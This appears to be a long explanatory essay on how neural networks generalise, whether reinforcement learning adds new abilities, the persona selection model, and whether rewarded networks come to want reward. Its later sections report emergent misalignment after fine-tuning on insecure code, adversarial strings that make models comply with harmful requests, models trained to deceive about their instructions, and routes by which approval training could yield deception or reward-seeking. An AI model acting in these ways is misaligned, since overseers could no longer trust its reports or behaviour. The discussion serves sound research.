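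Varied training data doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then widened the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner. Gradient descent only improves the average score, so a rule that is usually right can survive many counterexamples, whereas one counterexample was enough to eliminate a rule in the earlier table of shapes.

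In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the trainer meant "yellow" or "line", which can't be determined from the training data.

### Shortcuts and repeated runs

Similar problems had already appeared in supervised learning. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned to reproduce the labels, which they must have memorised, since there was no rule to find. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a concept.

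Testing on held-out examples rules out pure memorisation, but the test examples usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same coincidences. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues called relying on such a coincidence "shortcut learning". One of their examples was a pneumonia-detection network that relied on a mark showing which hospital had taken the X-ray. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a shortcut in a language model, which judged whether reviews were positive partly by which actors they named.

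McCoy and colleagues (2020) showed that the rule a network learns can vary from one training run to the next. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random elements of training. On ordinary test questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. In the same year, D'Amour and colleagues reported similar differences between equally accurate models in medical imaging and other fields, and called the problem underspecification.

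### Predicting orbits without gravity

These shortcuts were in fairly small models with narrow tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network needs the right concepts to predict a rich enough set of data almost perfectly. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match.

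By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output this force, then used a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to the correct law every time. The program will find some formula for almost any numbers, so the five formulas are better evidence that the network had no single law than that it had learned five.

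The researchers found a likely reason for such failures by studying the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move in millions of games, and the predicted moves were nearly always legal. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, yet the legal moves on the incorrect reconstruction frequently matched those on the real board. The network had learned enough about the board to predict a legal move, which was what the training rewarded.

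Pre-training on Othello didn't help the transformer learn new tasks about the board either. Vafa and colleagues measured how consistently it gave the same answer for different games that had reached the same position, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.70, and one that started the new tasks from random weights scored 0.71. Pre-training did raise this score for other kinds of network.

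Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with planets to the form of the inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random embedding, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead. They also added noise to the inputs during training, to make the network less sensitive to its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could see, and measured how well they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal activity:

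| Quantity (R²) | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the orbit | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network can work out the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

For example, a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1 has an acceleration of 1 in suitable units. With a time step of 0.2, if its horizontal position was 0.9801 one step ago and is 1 now, the formula gives 2 − 0.9801 − 0.04 = 0.9799 for the next position. The true value is 0.9801.

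With 100 positions, the network could fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. This also gave more accurate predictions over long stretches. The ellipse was therefore a better solution for the network's task than the force a physicist would have wanted.

Liu and colleagues used a simpler version of the task, with a single time step, and had to know in advance which quantities to look for. Finding a quantity in a network's activity also doesn't show that the network can use it for new problems, the ability Vafa and colleagues tested. Still, the results suggest that the original failure came from particular design choices rather than a general inability of transformers to represent forces.

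### Defining a concept and using it

A language model that can define a concept may still fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one, and they misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples they were shown. (The paper reports this last figure as 0.55, on a scale where guessing counts as 1.) GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

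The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the study didn't test people, and that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The post also points out that reasoning models were more consistent. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to judge their own examples, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini less than 2 per cent.

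Newer models have replaced all of these, and the 2025 failure rates shouldn't be applied to the newer ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a different set of tasks. The models mostly recognised their own valid examples of a concept, scoring an average of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they had to list true examples and then check them, the average was 0.60.

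In a medical test, the models that applied concepts more consistently were also more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified. A model can apply a concept consistently even if it has learned the wrong one.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) also found uneven abilities when it compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. On one kind of problem, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing than at judging, and Opus only 0.08 lower, but both had a large gap on code.

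Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual way. The researchers then asked for five other uses of the same rule:

- write it as a program
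- tell valid pairs from invalid ones
- create a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The models passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test, since a model with an independent 90 per cent chance on each would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning, and no formal study has measured how people would do. Results also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. However, the requirement to pass all five tests doesn't alone explain why the models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program.

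*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a language model that produces such results may have a real but poorly integrated understanding, rather than only the illusion of one. The abilities to carry out a task, explain it and spot errors in it usually go together in people, though not perfectly, but a model can have one without the others.

### Broader data and similar representations

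The CoinRun repair suggests why varied training data should help. A shortcut is useful to a network only if it works in most of the training data, and fewer shortcuts do when the data are more varied. More data can also help even if they are no more varied. Liu and colleagues found that, in a one-dimensional version of their task, ten times as much data reduced the error in the network's map of positions about fourteenfold. The benefit levelled off when the network had 7,000 bins to learn, and reducing the number of bins helped far more.

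If better training leads networks towards the right concepts, separately trained networks should become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text.

To test this, researchers give two networks matching inputs, such as a photograph and its caption, and compare the resulting activity. One method compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. Another only checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. For example, if "dog" is at a distance of 1 from "wolf" and 5 from "car" in one network, and 1 and 50 in the other, its nearest neighbour is "wolf" in both, even though "car" is ten times farther away in the second.

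In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) estimated how much similarity would appear by chance by shuffling the inputs so that they no longer matched and using the resulting scores as a baseline. Large models can look more alike partly because they have more layers to compare. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 have 2,304, so the best match will tend to be higher even if the networks have nothing in common. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), correcting for chance similarity largely removed the trend towards overall similarity in larger models. The trend towards shared neighbours remained, though the distances between those neighbours didn't converge.

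Researchers dispute even this conclusion. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying the correction to the best match across layers can itself make the overall trend disappear. They therefore regard overall convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging towards.

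Shared neighbours are good evidence that different networks pick up much of the same structure, which makes it less likely that each one learns its own arbitrary concepts. But different networks can also learn the same thing without it being what the trainer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents from several random starts, and the agents consistently ran past the coin. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that similarity between two representations doesn't establish what either represents, because both could reflect the same spurious correlation.

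### Do human teachers have the same problem?

The examples people learn from also fit more than one rule. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit", or something else that is present whenever a rabbit is.

Beger and colleagues describe a case in which programmers took different rules from the same ARC puzzle. The puzzle shows three-by-three grids with one grey cell in each row, and the position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row. Two projects wrote programs to generate more examples of the puzzle. One kept the grid at three by three, while the other allowed wider grids and divided each row into three regions. Both rules fit every example in the original puzzle.

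Mancoridis and colleagues offer an explanation for why a short exam can usually identify the people who understand a concept. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people tend to misunderstand it in only a few. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same error when defining a haiku and when writing one. The exam works as long as its questions rule out each of the usual mistakes.

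The same exam may not work for a language model, which can make other mistakes. As with the table of shapes, a test that is long enough for a learner with few candidate rules can be far too short for one with many.

The forum post's objection about memorised definitions also applies here. Human exams aren't perfect, and without a human baseline nobody can say how much people and models differ.

Teachers can also state the rule in words and answer questions about cases the examples didn't cover, neither of which happens in ordinary training. A person told to "get the coin" would probably know what to do if the coin were on the left, and could ask if unsure. The CoinRun agent couldn't ask, so its trainers had to notice the ambiguity themselves and add levels with the coin in other places.

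## Does later training teach a language model anything new?

Later training can teach a language model new things, but much of the improvement comes from making existing abilities more reliable. A pre-trained model can already solve many problems some of the time and write in the voice of many kinds of character, so later training can select among these abilities and characters. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to the abilities, and the answer depends partly on how many attempts the pre-trained model gets at each problem.

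### Counting attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 256 attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 92 per cent of the time. Training that raises the chance to 60 per cent greatly improves the score on a single attempt, but makes little difference to someone who can check 256 answers.

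Averaging over several problems can even make the trained model look worse. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B:

| | A, per attempt | B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain why a trained model can do better than its base model when both get few attempts at a problem, but worse when both get many. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it can make the model worse at one problem if the model improves more on others.

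### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better on the first attempt at every mathematics test, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. Tests of coding and visual mathematics gave similar results.

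In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, gradually fell. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. For two of these problems, the researchers checked how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that they were the kinds of answer the base model tends to give. They concluded that current training methods make correct reasoning easier to sample but don't add new reasoning.

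Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found valid reasoning from the base model on five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and from the trained model on four of six. The coding results are stronger evidence on this point, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

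### Longer training

One objection is that the reinforcement learning runs were too short, or covered subjects the base models already knew well. Nvidia's 2025 ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for much longer and took steps to keep its answers varied. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared two of the resulting models with the original model on each question, allowing at least 1,024 attempts, and usually several thousand in mathematics.

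The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both solved another 2,388, and neither solved 793. Some of these changes would occur by chance. If a question has a success rate of one in n, at least one of n attempts will succeed about 63 per cent of the time, so two runs of the same model would often differ on it. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

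Reinforcement learning still made a large practical difference. On a hard graph-colouring task, the earlier ProRL model answered 96 per cent of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model, although both reached 100 per cent when allowed 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the ProRL model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3 per cent of the problems within 8,192 attempts and the earlier ProRL model solved 83.3 per cent, a difference of three problems out of 30. With that many attempts, a random guesser would almost certainly get every problem right, so a model whose wrong answers are more varied has an advantage. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often makes a model's final answers less varied.

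Further training doesn't always cause these losses. Wu and colleagues also trained a different base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in two ways on the same set of mathematics problems. The number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell on four of six tests after reinforcement learning, but stayed the same or rose on all six after supervised fine-tuning.

### Rewards that carry no information

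Wu and colleagues also cite a finding by Shao and others (2025) that models can benefit even from noisy or spurious rewards. The two cases differ. Suppose a grader marks each answer wrongly with probability q, whatever the answer is. If the true reward is r, which is 0 or 1, the average reward the model receives is

q + (1 − 2q) × r

The constant term q doesn't affect the average update, so the noise multiplies that update by 1 − 2q. A grader that is wrong 30 per cent of the time still moves the model in the right direction on average, at 40 per cent of the normal strength. A grader that tosses a coin has q = 0.5, so its average update is zero.

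If a model improves steadily under rewards assigned at random, the improvement must come from another part of the training procedure, such as the clipping of large updates. Training has then probably strengthened tendencies the model already had, which happen to help on the test. This is good evidence for selection in that experiment, but it doesn't show that informative rewards only select. For example, a model could not learn what an unfamiliar function does from random rewards.

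### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, addressed this problem by inventing 25 functions that transform strings of letters and giving them meaningless names such as "func_16". They first fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights until it could apply each function from its name alone. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, rewarding only the correct final string. They tested the model on problems using functions that were not in the reinforcement learning stage.

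Accuracy on combinations of three functions rose from about 5 to 30 per cent, and on combinations of four from about 1 to 15 per cent. The model with later training kept its advantage on these harder problems when both models had many attempts, but the original model caught up on easy problems. Yuan and colleagues call the usual result a "reranking illusion", because an average over easy and hard problems can hide new abilities on the hard ones.

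The skill also carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic task described earlier. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills, but had learned to combine functions only on strings, solved 35 per cent of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty. This suggests that it had learned something about combining steps in general.

### Better steps or better chains?

Wang and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for such gains. If a problem needs five independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If training raises the success rate on each step to 0.9, that probability becomes 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

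The effect grows with the length of the problem. With twenty steps, the same improvement raises the probability of success from about one in a million to 12 per cent. The original model could in principle solve the problem, but it would need about a million attempts on average, which is too many to be practical.

To test this, Wang and colleagues invented exercises in four algebraic systems, trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, and tested them on problems requiring two to five. The models' success on whole problems correlated strongly with the product of their accuracies on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. They count the result as a new capability because they define a model as incapable of a task if it would be expected to produce no correct answer in 128 attempts.

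That definition depends a lot on the number of attempts. In their example, a problem has five steps that each succeed 30 per cent of the time, so the whole problem is solved 0.24 per cent of the time. They describe this as zero successes in 128 attempts, but the chance of at least one success is 27 per cent in 128 attempts and 92 per cent in 1,024. The same training could therefore count as creating an ability if the test allows 128 attempts, and as amplifying an existing one if it allows 1,024.

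Step accuracy can't be the whole explanation either. When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on single functions only, the model reached about 90 per cent on those. If the steps were independent and combining them added no errors, it should have scored about 81 per cent on two functions and 73 per cent on three. It scored below 25 per cent on two and close to zero on three, so it must have had trouble carrying out one step after another. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), skills transfer more easily from combined tasks to individual ones, since training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

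### The first success

Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

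*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile them. Its experiment used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9. For example, F turns 47182 into 71824, and G then turns that into 01824. Each test problem combined two to four operations and included both F and G. Three small models received different fine-tuning and then identical reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The table shows their accuracy on a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

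| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |

In the second row, all three models could carry out F and G perfectly, yet only Gemma learned to combine them. Qu found from Gemma's records that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. These rare successes were apparently enough for learning to start. The Qwen models had no such successes, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

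This fits both earlier results. The Llama model that Yuan and colleagues used already solved a few combined problems before reinforcement learning, so there were correct answers to reward. The model in *Select and Improve* may have solved none until it saw some two-part examples.

Another group of models in the same experiment learned F first and saw G only inside 300 worked combinations. Reinforcement learning raised their accuracy from less than 1 per cent to between 17 and 40 per cent. Before reinforcement learning, these models sometimes used G correctly within a longer solution, but failed almost every time when asked to apply it by itself. They couldn't reuse G outside the context in which they had learned it, so they would only partly pass the earlier tests for having a concept.

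Reinforcement learning can also build new procedures out of small steps. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an artificial grammar in which the researchers knew every basic rule and could see every step. The base model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them within 16. During training, it first became more reliable at single steps and then formed shortcuts that combined several steps into one. This resembles the chunking that Rule and Piantadosi describe.

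The skills that models have gained through reinforcement learning so far have limits. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models could transfer and combine the coding skills they had learned this way, but solved almost none of the problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

The models in these studies have between 1 and 32 billion weights, and many of the tasks are artificial, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial training runs. Reinforcement learning can do more in other settings. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games. A network that plays against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, so it wins some games even as a beginner. A language model working on a hard mathematics problem may fail on every attempt, which leaves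 no successful attempts to reinforce.

### Selecting a character

Post-training also changes how a model behaves towards people. The persona selection model holds that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues trace versions of this idea back to 2022. Their contribution is to state it as a theory that makes predictions. Under this theory, one can guess what a training example will do by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

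The best-known evidence is *emergent misalignment*, which is what Betley and others (2025) called the broad hostility that can follow training on insecure code. A similar effect appears without any malice. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. The two tasks have little in common, but a writer of that period would have used both the old bird names and the old number of states.

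A small calculation shows how the selection is supposed to work. Suppose the Assistant could be one of two characters, and the model gives "well-meaning" a probability of 98 per cent and "malicious" 2 per cent. A user asks for ordinary code, and the training example contains a hidden vulnerability. A well-meaning programmer would write this 0.1 per cent of the time, a malicious one 50 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, which multiplies each character's probability by how well it predicted the example, the new probability of "malicious" is

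(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 91 per cent

Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, and each character would comply 90 per cent of the time. The same code is then not evidence for either character, so the probability of "malicious" stays at 2 per cent.

Adding such a request to the training prompts is called *inoculation prompting*. Marks and colleagues compare it with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, whereas praise for real bullying would encourage the child to bully.

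The update rule supports the same conclusion without referring to characters. When a network gives an output a probability of p, the push to raise that output's score is proportional to 1 − p. In the example, the model gives the vulnerable code a probability of about 1 per cent if nobody asked for it and 90 per cent if somebody did, so the push is about ten times stronger in the first case. When somebody asked for the code, the features the network used to follow the request already account for most of the output, so less error is left to change anything else. Bayes' rule is only an analogy here, and Marks and colleagues think it is probably too strong to claim that fine-tuning is simply a kind of Bayesian updating.

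Models can also pick up a trait from a description. Berglund and others (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. This is closer to the everyday meaning of teaching than training on demonstrations is, because the trainers stated the fact and the model applied it.

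### Evidence from inside the model

If post-training mostly selects characters, it should reuse the features that pre-training built. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also worked well on the post-trained version, which suggests that many features keep their meaning.

Stronger evidence comes from interventions. Wang and others (2025) found a feature that had become more active in versions of GPT-4o that were broadly misaligned after narrow training. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Turning the feature up made the model more misaligned and turning it down made it less so, which shows that the feature affects the behaviour.

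Lu and others (2025) found a direction in models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Pushing a model's activity along this direction, away from the Assistant, seemed to make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant. The same direction already existed in the base models, where it appeared to represent helpful, professional people.

These findings may overstate how much post-training reuses features from pre-training. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that those features might be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would mostly find the old ones.

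### What fits less well

Language models make some mistakes that don't resemble those of any human character. Models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Researchers can also find meaningless strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests, although these strings wouldn't persuade any plausible character.

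Marks and colleagues explain these as failures of execution. An author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write clever characters who believe it too, and a model with limited abilities will similarly portray the Assistant badly. This explanation is reasonable for any single case, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any behaviour that fits no character can count as a poor portrayal. Predictions made in advance are a better test. For example, the theory predicts that if a model must keep its instructions confidential, training it to say it doesn't know them will make it more willing to lie in general than training it to say it can't share them.

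In a coin-flip experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a *user* was about to report the result of a toss. Heads would mean a simple probability question for the Assistant, and tails a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task Claude prefers, whereas the base model was usually close to even.

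The words were supposed to be the user's, so the coin should have stayed fair if post-training had changed only the Assistant's character. It didn't, so at least some of the Assistant's preferences had spread to other text the model produces. But post-trained models often behave much like base models when there is no conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

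Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. Post-training might add a mechanism that chooses between characters. For example, it might switch characters until one holds the user's attention, even if no character has that aim. They expect that much more post-training could make models less like any character from pre-training, but they didn't notice this happening in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

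### Selecting, refining and teaching

The three words describe different amounts of information that the model still needs. Picking out an answer that a model gives with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. An answer it gives once in a hundred attempts takes about 7 bits, and the twenty-step problem with even odds at each step takes 20. For a random network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular 1,000-token answer would take more than 16,000 bits.

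"Selecting" suits the first case, such as the graph-colouring task, where the starting model already found correct answers and reinforcement learning made them common. "Refining" suits training that improves individual steps or extends two-step solutions to longer ones, because each stage builds on a skill the model already has but the result can be far beyond what the original model could do in practice.

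The word "teaching" fits best when the information comes from outside the model. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and found that it solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. Qu's models could not learn G from rewards when their training had covered only F, but they learned it from examples. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how far fine-tuning can teach models new abilities. Donoway and others (2025) found that small language models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch, while Guo and others (2025) found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes.

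The same distinction applies to character. Pre-training text is full of helpful professionals, so a few examples may be enough to select one. But it contains few characters who are comfortable with having no lasting memory or with being switched off. Marks and colleagues suggest that developers who want such an assistant write stories and descriptions of one to add to the training data, so that later training can select that character.

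## Does a rewarded network come to want reward?

A rewarded network can come to want reward, but this doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. The reward determines how training changes the weights, and a network can score highly without representing reward at all. Language models are a harder case because they learn what rewards and graders are during pre-training, and some of them act on what they predict a grader will reward.

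Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Similarly, a pupil who works only for prizes would skip the work if they could get the prize without it. Wanting reward in this sense doesn't have to involve feelings.

### What reward does in Turner's account

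Turner, an AI-alignment researcher, discusses methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the reward only scales the update. He suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds less like something an agent would enjoy.

In his main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the network is recognising trash, picking it up and moving it, so the updates strengthen those computations. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, but its training has given it no reason to aim for that. It may even avoid the button, because if it came to spend its time pressing it, it would put away less trash.

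One could object that thoughts about reward would also occur early in training and become stronger. Turner answers with the example of a robot that puts away trash in a blue room. The robot always sees a blue wall after putting trash away, yet nobody expects it to develop a goal of seeing blue walls, and he asks why reward should be different.

Another objection is that training selects for networks that get high reward, so it should produce networks that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people don't generally aim to do that. Selection also favours anything that always accompanies reward, such as running right in the CoinRun training levels.

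Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. The guarantees require far more exploration than any real agent can do, because trying every possible action would soon destroy it.

None of this rules out reward-seeking. If someone thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" just before eating it, the reward may reinforce that thought. Turner expected reward-seeking motives to develop but to stay weaker than motives about the tasks themselves.

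### Shaping and selecting

Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* restates part of Turner's argument and compares reinforcement learning to breeding dogs that sit. It describes training from the network's point of view, as if the network were conscious. The network wakes up without memories, acts, loses consciousness and wakes up again slightly altered, but it never receives the reward.

Turner describes training as shaping, or "chiseling", while Ringer describes it as selection. Both descriptions fit the same updates. Someone thinking about selection asks which finished networks would score well, and a network that collects trash and one that seeks reward both would, whereas someone thinking about shaping asks what the network was already computing when it was rewarded, because each update modifies those computations. Turner still uses the selection view to think of possible failures, but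 then looks for a series of small updates that could produce each one.

Ringer uses the selection view to distinguish two ways training on human approval could lead to deception. A person might approve of a misleading answer by mistake, and the update would make such answers more likely even if the network had no goal. Alternatively, training might produce a network that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with approval, and deceiving people might help it reach that goal.

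Ringer adds that a network's learned goal will obviously not be "get more reward", because the network never sees the reward. But a network could learn to pursue a reward it never sees, just as a student who never finds out their marks can still write what they think the examiner likes. A language model can learn from its pre-training text that somebody will probably score its answers.

### Systems that do aim at reward

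Some systems optimize for reward because their designers built them to. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim, one participant gives the example of AlphaGo, which at each step of its search picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning plus a bonus for exploring. Another example is "best-of-n" sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. In both cases the search optimizes for predicted reward, even if the network that proposes the moves or answers doesn't. Turner accepts hand-written planners as exceptions but doesn't expect them to lead to general AI.

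The writer Gwern makes a stronger objection in the same discussion, arguing that a simple training method can produce a network that seeks reward. If only the left of two levers gives reward, a network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left one. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its weights. Turner's description fits this network well.

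REINFORCE can also train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. If the levers swap payoffs often enough during training, the network learns to detect the swap. Once training ends and its weights are fixed, it still changes levers after a few failures.

Bayes' rule shows why a few failures are enough to justify switching levers. Suppose the better lever pays 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, and that there is a 1 per cent chance they have just swapped. A failure on the lever that was better is three times as likely if they have swapped. Four failures in a row therefore raise the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 81:99, and a fifth raises them to 243:99, which makes the other lever the better choice. Training rewards a network for behaving as if it had made this calculation.

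Even though a training method doesn't pursue reward, the networks it produces might. Gwern compares this with evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can. The example depends, however, on the network receiving its rewards as input. Language models don't usually receive a running score, though a model that writes code often receives test results that determine its reward.

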